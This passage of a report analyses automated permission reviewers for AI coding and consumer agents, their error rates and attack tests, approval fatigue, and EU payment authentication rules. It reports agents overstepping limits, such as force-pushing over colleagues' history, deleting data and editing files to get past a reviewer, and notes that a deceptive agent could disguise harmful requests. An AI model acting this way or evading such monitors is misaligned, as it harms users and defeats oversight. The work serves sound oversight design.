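The second check removes about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage those actions do. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, then over 10,000 actions the second check avoids about 809 false blocks and lets through about one more harmful action. If each false block costs 10 cents in repeated work, the second check saves money overall only when the average harmful action costs less than about $78.

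That is reasonable for an agent that might overwrite a scratch file, but not for one that might delete customer records. A company would do better to use a stricter check where the possible loss is large. Anthropic has since done something similar for data leaks by designing the reviewer never to approve them. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

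The 17 percent figure represents only about 9 misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. All 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes over the shared history. The user asked for a clean-up, but not one that could erase colleagues' work. In other cases, the reviewer took approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would also stop the agent from deciding many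 details that users are happy to leave to it.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness using 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scale or risk was not. It examined 253 actions that changed something. According to a summary on besthub.dev, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of those actions never reached the reviewer because they were edits to project files. Every unsafe edit among them went through. The agent could sometimes edit a file to get a result that the reviewer might have blocked if the agent had used a shell command.

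These results cast doubt on the decision to let project edits skip review. Anthropic justifies that decision by saying that people can review the edits through version control, but this is true only of files that Git tracks. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous, so the results don't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI released a comparable feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, and the reviewer judges only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way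 to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

The sandbox therefore provides much of the protection, because it limits what most actions can do whether or not the reviewer would judge them correctly. Claude Code users can run auto mode inside a sandbox too, but they don't have to.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that has access to more information than Claude Code's does. It gets the relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up. It could therefore check whether "job abc123" exists and who owns it. But this access also exposes the reviewer, like the agent, to text planted by an attacker.

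Codex also gives users less power to override a denial. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer considers the request again and may still refuse.

In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 83 percent that Claude Code's reviewer caught in March, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Testers misled it, it can't catch harm done inside the sandbox, and an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary.

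### Auto mode against ordinary users

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with its 1,053 testers on the same dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from auto mode's 89.0 percent to just 89.6 percent. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less dangerous to everybody.

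The study tested only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The evidence that auto mode rarely blocks harmless actions comes from the March test. Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model and added many kinds of action to its list, so the false block rate may have changed.

Anthropic also reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a refusal, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful. But if the reviewer blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, about 10 percent of sessions with around 26 harmless actions each would include a refusal even if the agents never tried anything dangerous.

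A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session's harm from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval.

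This comparison was not randomised, because users chose their own mode. Someone who followed Anthropic's advice would have kept manual approval for the most dangerous work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people in auto mode may have given their agents longer tasks, with more chances to do harm. Some users in manual mode also had standing rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person may not have approved the harmful action.

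The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often each mode's sessions were flagged. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The reported percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The grading is also uncertain, because the model that graded the sessions may overlook the same kinds of harm as the model that reviewed the actions. Randomly assigning new users to the two modes would give a much better answer.

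### Beyond coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that auto mode was also the default on every Claude Code plan by 23 November. But Anthropic's August figures come only from Claude Code, and people use the other apps for more than programming.

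Yan studied a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, which is closer to that kind of use. Automated review was no safer there, since people who were asked to approve every action stopped slightly more of the unrequested ones. Yan didn't test that difference directly, so it may be due to chance.

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. If it had blocked those ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped every unrequested action but also three required ones.

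Blocking would also have frustrated many participants. In the group with automated review, 84 percent approved the unrequested call to the airport. Exactly half approved $12 of travel insurance, so no single decision about it could have suited everyone. A reviewer can reasonably block a command that wipes a shared disk unless the user asked for it, but it often has to ask the user about small purchases and messages because only the user knows what they want.

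### Deliberate attacks and Willison's objections

Anthropic had outside firms test auto mode against deliberate attempts to make an agent do harm. In one test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the reviewer missed 12 percent of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterward. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

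A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with the safeguards off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The test was more informative about Codex, where Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results came out.

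Willison asks for independent confirmation and points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about attackers hijacking an agent than about accidents, and he would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm.

Limiting an agent's access works even when every reviewer is wrong, as a narrower token would have at PocketOS. But somebody has to set up the limits, and the agent can't do a task that needs the missing access. A company can block the access an agent never needs and use a reviewer for the rest.

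### When everyone has the same reviewer

A weakness in one automated reviewer affects everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent propose the same wrong action to a reviewer that catches 89 percent of the kinds of wrong action and gives the same answer each time. There is an 11 percent chance that all 1,000 actions go ahead, and otherwise none do, so the average is 110.

Now suppose 1,000 people review the actions independently. Each has only the testers' 13.6 percent chance of refusing, but the first refusal stops all the remaining copies, so on average only about six wrong actions go ahead. The people do better in this example only because someone acts on the first refusal. If nobody does, about 864 go ahead.

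The agent and the reviewer may also share a misunderstanding, since Anthropic trains both. The reviewer normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but if the agent runs on the older Sonnet 4.6, the reviewer does too. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer, but doesn't help if both make the same mistake independently.

One advantage of a shared AI reviewer is that once somebody finds a weakness, the developer can correct it for every user with an update, which can't be done for human approvers who are inattentive because they are tired. Until the weakness is found and corrected, a company that runs many agents needs some way to notice when the same harmful action keeps getting through.

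### Careful experts and high stakes

Developers protecting their own live database may be much better reviewers than the testers were. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

Expertise may not make a person an independent check, though. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts work with an AI agent on a policy question. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, and only 15 percent of them mentioned the agent in any of their explanations. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable, and spotting a dangerous command is a different task. But an expert who has worked with an agent for an hour may have adopted its view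 of the problem by the time it asks for approval.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. The earlier example of deleting a storage volume shows why this second check can be worthwhile. If a deletion has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and a mistake could lose $50,000, an AI reviewer that catches 89 percent of wrong deletions still leaves an expected loss of $550 each time. A person who caught only 5 percent of what the reviewer missed, as the testers did, would prevent about $28 of that loss at a cost of about $8, while one who caught 80 percent would prevent $440.

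Users can keep auto mode and still get this second check by adding a rule that requires a prompt for particular commands, such as any that touch the live database. Claude Code will then ask a person about those commands, while the automated reviewer handles most of the rest.

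## Why do users and companies remove friction?

Users remove friction because it slows them down every day, while the accidents it prevents are rare and often hurt somebody else. Companies that sell agents also remove it because an agent that keeps stopping to ask is harder to sell.

In a February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people who had used it fewer than 50 times let the agent run without approving anything in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was more than 40 percent.

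By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's announcement of auto mode. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic says that 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow anything run through a general programming language such as Python. A user might write a Python rule so that the agent can run tests, but the same rule lets it run a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule, so between 24 and 48 percent of active users had given the agent almost unlimited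 use of their shell.

Some users probably remove friction without meaning to. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent of respondents said they were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4 percent said they would never allow it. Yet a standing rule that lets an agent run Python also lets it delete files without asking. The survey and Anthropic's data cover different people, but the same person could plausibly hold that view and write that rule.

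### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Anthropic's February study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

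The Decoder, a news site about AI, is more skeptical. It notes that experienced users give agents much more freedom but don't interrupt them much more often. About 91 percent of turns in their sessions still run without an interruption. Anthropic also doesn't report interruptions separately for sessions with automatic approval, so the people who interrupt may not be the ones who have stopped approving each action.

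Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17 percent, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the common reasons were about getting the task done.

People also supervise agents less when supervision is harder. On Anthropic's public API, 87 percent of tool calls in the simplest tasks appeared to involve a person, compared with 67 percent in complex tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

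Some of the decline may be benign, because agents need less help than they used to. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Experience may also change people's behaviour less than it appears to. The study of automatic approval covered only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it was averaging about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

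When agents edit ordinary code, users who stop approving each action probably do monitor the work instead, and this is often sensible. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9 percent of respondents said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and a developer who finds a bad edit afterwards can usually reverse it. A later review can reveal the damage from an irreversible action but can't undo it, so a user who switches off the prompts without adding another check loses oversight of such actions.

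### What a waiting agent costs

When an agent works for under a minute at a time, its user is usually still at the screen when it asks a question. In early 2026, half of all Claude Code turns still lasted about 45 seconds or less. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

A missed permission prompt can stall a long run for hours. If an agent asks for permission at 11 p.m. and the user sees the request at 8 a.m., the company loses nine hours of work over a question that might take ten seconds to answer. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished code by morning. With manual approval, their work could stop at the first prompt after everyone had gone home.

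Users who run agents in parallel have more prompts to read. If each agent produces 20 prompts an hour and each prompt takes 15 seconds to read properly, one agent takes up five minutes of its user's hour, five agents take up 25, and twelve take up the whole hour. The user has to stop reading the prompts, run fewer agents or hand the decisions to software.

Automated review keeps some of the protection without asking users to approve each action. Users may switch to it from bypass mode, which skips permission checks, as often as from careful approval. Anthropic says that Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode because approval prompts were leading engineers to skip permission checks altogether.

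Even small costs can push people toward less safe options. Claude Code's automated reviewer uses extra tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and users had to pay for them. Bypass mode, the least safe option, has no reviewer, so it was slightly cheaper. In August 2026, Anthropic dropped the charge on its individual and Team plans.

### How much faster is it?

Anthropic reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated this figure, and part of the difference may come from other differences between people who choose auto mode and those who don't.

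Suppose a company has equal numbers of heavy users, who submit 8 pull requests a week, and light users, who submit 5. Three-quarters of the heavy users and a quarter of the light users turn on auto mode, which has no effect on anyone's output. The people using auto mode will still average 7.25 pull requests a week, 26 percent more than the 5.75 the others average.

The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work. Somebody has to review each pull request, and an agent that never waits can produce many small ones. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which developers left fewer comments on code co-written with AI and merged it faster than purely human code. This could mean the code was easy to approve or that developers reviewed it less closely.

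In a field study at Microsoft, developers who adopted coding agents had a lasting increase in merged pull requests. This supports using agents, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the agents from the benefit of removing their approval prompts. To measure the benefit of removing prompts, a company could randomly assign developers to manual approval or auto mode and count finished features, later repairs and accidents as well as pull requests.

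The true gain from removing prompts could be far below 25 percent and still persuade people. Saving 20 minutes of an eight-hour day is a gain of only about 4 percent, but if a developer's time costs a dollar a minute, it is worth $20 a day to the employer, and the developer notices it immediately.

### Why a good record misleads

Suppose saving those 20 minutes also adds a 1 in 2,000 chance each day of an accident that costs $100,000. The expected loss is $50 a day, so skipping the prompts is not worth it overall. But if the developer bears only $2,000 of that cost, in overtime and embarrassment, their share of the expected loss is $1 a day.

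Developers who skip the prompts are also unlikely to learn the risk from experience. Over a year of 230 working days, about 89 percent of them will have no accident. They will each have saved about 77 hours and may reasonably feel that the prompts were pointless.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, calls this kind of drift "normalization of deviance." People take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut gradually becomes the normal way to work. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), he compares it to the way hospital staff stop responding to alarms after enough false ones.

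An employer with 200 such developers can see a risk that a single developer can't. Without the prompts, it should expect about 23 accidents a year, costing $2.3 million, while saving time worth $920,000. If it bears the whole loss, it has good reason to keep the prompts or find a cheaper check. But if its customers bear 70 percent of the loss, the accidents cost the company $690,000 a year, which is less than the value of the time saved, so it too gains by removing the prompts.

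### What consumer agents ask people to confirm

If competition weakens safeguards, we would expect companies to drop confirmations as rival agents appear. The record so far is mixed.

OpenAI's early web agent, Operator, was supposed to ask for approval before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. Futurism complained that this "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user. The confirmations also failed at least once. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs in an incident a Washington Post columnist made public. OpenAI's next version, ChatGPT agent, asked before purchases and emails and was trained to refuse bank transfers.

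In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that each have their own computer and keep working between conversations. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents them as a challenge to Meta's agent, Muse, and notes that they launched less than a day after OpenAI delayed a new model over safety concerns. The main attraction of dots is their independence. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise of finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask".

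OpenAI lets users decide more in advance so that its AI agents, called dots, don't have to ask at every step. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users define what a dot may do on its own and can set custom rules, and that a separate check takes place before it acts. When a dot looks for useful work in the background, it uses read-only tools. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after the user approved.

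ChatGPT's settings for connected apps offer a similar choice, with options to allow reading, low-risk actions or everything. OpenAI lists sending messages, editing or deleting files, changing access, making purchases and sharing sensitive information as actions that may need extra review. But a user tired of prompts can choose the widest setting once, much as Claude Code users write a Python rule.

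By contrast, OpenAI has kept friction in front of purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every purchase a dot makes through the company's new wallet requires a Face ID check, which the agent can't complete by itself. OpenAI may keep this check because people notice wrong charges on their cards and ask for refunds, so the company hears about mistakes quickly and may have to deal with the cost. It is less likely to hear about or have to deal with a badly judged email to a third party.

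Not every company has moved towards fewer prompts. According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the French company's Work agent stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This is close to the old Operator rule but applies more widely.

These examples show that companies now advertise how little their agents need from users, and that at least one company has kept a strict check on spending, but not that competition caused either choice. Better evidence would be a company dropping a confirmation soon after a rival did, for instance if OpenAI removed a step that Meta had just removed from Muse. Competition can also reward safety. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode compares the mode's resistance to attacks with that of OpenAI's Codex, which gives OpenAI a reason to improve.

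Business customers get more say over defaults than individuals, who mostly get whatever the company has chosen. Anthropic turned auto mode on for individuals and small teams first and promised to email Enterprise administrators before turning it on for their organisations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a preview for large organisations that ran until 18 November 2026, after which dots became available unless an administrator opted out. A large customer can negotiate or leave, and it has staff whose job is to think about accidents.

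### Amazon puts friction back

Amazon instead decided to add friction in March 2026, after its shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes to the most important parts of the site.

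The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day programme that required extra approvals and two reviewers for each change to about 335 critical systems, including those for orders and payments. Amazon's cloud business had already made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an outage in December 2025, The Stack reported.

The Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of how much AI contributed to the March outages. The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document had listed changes made with generative AI as one cause of a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon said in a published correction that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool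 had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

The two accounts could both be right, because Amazon's correction covers outages over about a week, whereas the internal document described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. Both sides also have interests at stake. Amazon, for example, sells AI coding tools and had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, partly on the promise of greater efficiency.

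The Financial Times and Amazon disagree more directly about approvals. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Amazon's denial is compatible with the 90-day programme, which applied to critical systems regardless of how an engineer had written the change.

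Reviewing every change to a critical system is sensible because it gives someone a chance to question a bad change, whether it came from an agent, a wiki or an engineer. If Amazon's account is correct, a rule limited to AI-written code would not have applied to any of the March incidents, including the one that began with an AI tool's advice.

The 90 days of extra reviews ended around June. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it then dropped them, extended them or made some permanent, and it has published no figures on whether they reduced outages. Even a fall in outages would be weak evidence that the reviews worked, because four severe incidents in a week is unusual and the following weeks would probably have had fewer anyway.

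Amazon's later statements put more weight on speed. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the company tells engineers that AI will be at the centre of their work. Amazon prefers to judge them by long-term results, but says that some teams have instead used measures such as adoption of AI tools and the number of code changes. It calls these measures "deeply flawed" but says that they currently track results well. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the memo also recommends watching the lowest tenth of AI adoption to find teams that are holding back.

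An engineer in such a team can raise their numbers by making more changes, but gets no visible credit when a slow review prevents an outage. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) described a team in Amazon's cloud business that took an AI model from concept to public release in under a week. Amazon added friction when outages were clearly costing it sales, but every day it faces pressure to work faster. This doesn't show that it has abandoned its safeguards.

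### Should anyone have to approve every action?

Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather regulators ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Evidence on approval fatigue supports the objection to approving every action. Paid testers let most dangerous commands through, and more prompts would probably have made them worse at catching these commands.

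The argument doesn't justify removing approval from the few actions that most need it. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8 percent of tool calls are irreversible. If software could identify them correctly, requiring approval only for those calls would produce about 8 prompts per 1,000 calls instead of 1,000. Being able to intervene also doesn't replace approval when an action takes seconds and nobody can undo it.

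Anthropic earns more when agents run for longer, so it has a financial interest in its conclusion. Amazon does too, because, as Hembree notes, its cloud customers could run far fewer agents if a person had to review every action. Hembree also finds it significant that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM were all moving away from step-by-step human approval at about the same time. But all four sell AI products or services, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among companies with opposing interests would be.

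IBM adds the better argument that putting a person in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", a phrase quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. A company can require an employee to click through 300 prompts a day, which doesn't make the actions any safer, and then blame the employee for the one that went wrong.

### Making the one who chooses speed pay

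Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If an agent's script takes a system down, whoever deployed the agent is accountable, even if nobody approved the script.

This helps to establish what happened, but it puts the responsibility on someone who can't pay for a large loss and may not control the safeguards. An employee who could be blamed for everything might also demand approval for every trivial step, which would bring back the fatigue. Charging the loss to the team or company that decides how much friction to use would work better. In the earlier example, the company with 200 developers gained from removing prompts only because its customers bore 70 percent of the damage. If it had to compensate them in full, it would lose $2.3 million a year to save $920,000, which would give it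 a strong reason to look for a cheaper safeguard.

Insurance can make such losses harder to ignore by turning them into a regular bill. A manager who has never seen an agent delete a database may still notice if insurance costs twice as much when staff can bypass permission checks. But insurers would need to know how often each kind of setup fails, which they can't learn from incident reports. They would also have to allow for a fault in one popular model harming many customers at once. Insurance can't replace liability, because insurers pay for harm to outsiders only if the insured company owes them compensation.

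The companies that build agents should also bear part of the loss, because they choose the defaults and tune the automated reviewers. A user whose agent is wrongly blocked notices at once and may complain or switch to a competitor, but if the reviewer lets a harmful action through, the person harmed may never have heard of the product. A developer that hears mainly about false blocks will be tempted to make its reviewer too permissive, and paying a share of the damage would give it a reason not to.

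Each party's share of the loss should depend on how easily it could have prevented the deletion. At PocketOS, Crane could have checked what his token allowed, and Anthropic and Cursor could have made their agent more cautious. But Railway only had to extend its existing 48-hour delay to the API, which would have protected every customer. If Railway had expected to pay for deletions like this one, it would probably have extended the delay before April.

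## What do laws, standards and developers' own rules require?

Most laws, standards and developers' rules call for some human control over an agent's riskier actions without specifying how much is enough. European payment law is more exact. It requires an extra identity check for online payments by default, but one exemption lets a payment provider skip the check below set amounts, only while its fraud rate stays under set limits.

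### A check that providers can earn the right to skip

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) is in force and binds banks, card issuers and other payment providers. When a customer pays online, the provider must normally apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint).

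The provider must also make sure the customer knows the amount and the payee. The check produces a code valid only for that amount and payee, so an approval of €40 for a bookshop can't be used to send €4,000 somewhere else. Approvals for agents could work the same way, and lapse if the agent changes the file or the recipient after the user has approved the action.

Providers may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until the customer's payments since the last check total more than €100 or number more than five. Without such a running limit, an agent could avoid the check by splitting a large purchase into many small ones.

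For larger payments, the right to skip the check depends on the provider's fraud rate:

| Largest payment that can skip the check | Fraud limit for online card payments | Fraud limit for online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05 percent may skip the check on a card payment of €250 but not on one of €300. This exemption never covers payments above €500. The provider must also score the risk of each payment as it happens, and apply the check if it finds, for example, unusual spending, signs of malware or a payee in a high-risk location.

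The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments over 90 days, divided by the value of all online payments of the same type. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. A provider that exceeds a limit must tell its regulator immediately. After two quarters in a row above the limit, it loses the exemption for payments in that range. It can regain the exemption after one quarter within the limit. Auditors check the figures at least once a year.

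If fraud affected payments of every size at the same rate, the expected loss on the largest exempt card payment would be 13 cents under the €100 limit, 15 cents under the €250 limit and 5 cents under the €500 limit. If a customer's time is worth a euro a minute, a ten-second check costs about 17 cents, which is more than any of the expected losses it could prevent.

That comparison makes the exemption look better than it is, because the fraud rate also covers payments that customers did authenticate. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in a quarter. It exempts €20 million from authentication, with a fraud rate of 0.2 percent, and the other €80 million have a rate of 0.02 percent. The overall rate is 0.056 percent, so the provider stays within the limit for €250 payments. But the expected loss on an exempt €250 payment is 50 cents, and a ten-second check could easily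 be worthwhile. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator can detect such a gap, but the limit applies only to the overall rate.

### Fraud prevented and purchases lost

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area was €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). Payments with strong authentication generally had less fraud than those without it, especially card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. Some of that difference may be because criminals prefer foreign sellers for other reasons.

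The benefit is less clear for credit transfers. Some authenticated transfers have higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, which PwC Legal attributes mainly to providers applying the check to riskier payments. The check also does little against scams in which the victim willingly authenticates the payment. Such scams are the main reason customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, and the UK's bank holds are meant to address them.

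Standing permissions also seem to carry some risk. Customers can put payees on a trusted list and then pay them without the check. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports higher fraud rates in some of these cases, while rates stayed extremely low for companies that used their own secure payment systems.

There is less evidence on how many purchases the check prevents. *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a blog post by the consultancy Consult Hyperion, reports that critics expected an earlier draft to force up to 70 percent of online transactions through strong authentication. That forecast was about how often the check would interrupt people, many of whom would still have completed their purchase. In 2024, providers applied strong authentication to 64 percent of card payments by value but only 40 percent by number, largely because many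 card payments are contactless.

Even a few abandoned purchases would matter. Suppose a shop earns €10 on a €100 sale, and the check makes one honest customer in 100 give up. The check then costs the shop 10 cents per attempted purchase, close to the 13 cents of expected fraud at the limit for payments of that size. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of a replacement law, acknowledges that some people could not buy online at all because they couldn't complete the check. It would require providers to offer free methods that don't depend on a smartphone.

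### When an agent does the buying

*Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that the EU has no separate regime for payments by agents, so the existing authentication rules apply. Another law firm, Ashurst, says authentication is required when an agent starts a payment for somebody or sets up a mandate that lets a merchant collect payments later.

These rules assume that a person is paying. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that no current UK or EU rule explicitly addresses authentication that a human doesn't initiate. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, and its instructions may not specify the details that the approval code must contain. For example, a user who asks for a holiday costing less than £2,000 hasn't agreed to a particular hotel or price.

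The simplest solution is for the agent to find the hotel and fill in the booking, then have the user authenticate the exact payment. The user gets one prompt, just before the money moves, showing the amount and the payee. The Face ID check in OpenAI's wallet also comes at the point of purchase.

Freshfields describes other designs that let an agent pay while its user is asleep. A provider could give the agent a token, limited in time and scope, as proof that the user authenticated earlier. The user could also put a fixed sum into a separate wallet, which caps the loss. It is not settled whether a token can satisfy the authentication rules when the user hasn't yet chosen a payee, and Freshfields suggests firms may need to ask regulators. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, expects new UK rules on consent to payments by agents.

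Agents may also qualify for the risk-based exemption less often than people do. A burst of payment requests within seconds is normally a sign that a criminal has taken over an account, but an agent can produce one while doing what its user asked. Freshfields therefore recommends that fraud checks take the user's original instruction into account.

More basically, the exemption depends on the provider's fraud rate, and most mistakes by agents are not fraud. If an agent books the wrong week at a genuine hotel, the user may lose the money, but the fraud rate probably won't change. Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds or misreads its instructions. Freshfields suggests that UK regulators might follow their rule for scams, under which the two payment firms involved usually split the cost of reimbursing the victim, up to £85,000. That would give payment firms a reason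 to measure agents' mistakes as closely as fraud.

The replacement law would leave strong authentication largely as it is. A customer would authenticate once, when setting up a mandate that lets a merchant collect later payments without their involvement. The EBA would write new standards for risk analysis, so the limits in the table could change. The agreed text also asks for an assessment of whether to let providers report fraud for which they alone are liable. If the fraud rate then excluded all other fraud, a provider could keep its exemption while others bore large losses.

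None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 29 October 2026, but the European Parliament still has to vote on it (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The measures would take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so the current limits should remain in force until at least mid-2028.

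Linking friction to a measured failure rate is a good model for agents, but it needs a lot of data. A bank handles enough payments to tell a fraud rate of 0.01 percent from one of 0.06 percent. A company could use this approach for its agents' refunds or calendar changes, but not for their rarest and most dangerous actions.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) is binding but much less specific. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

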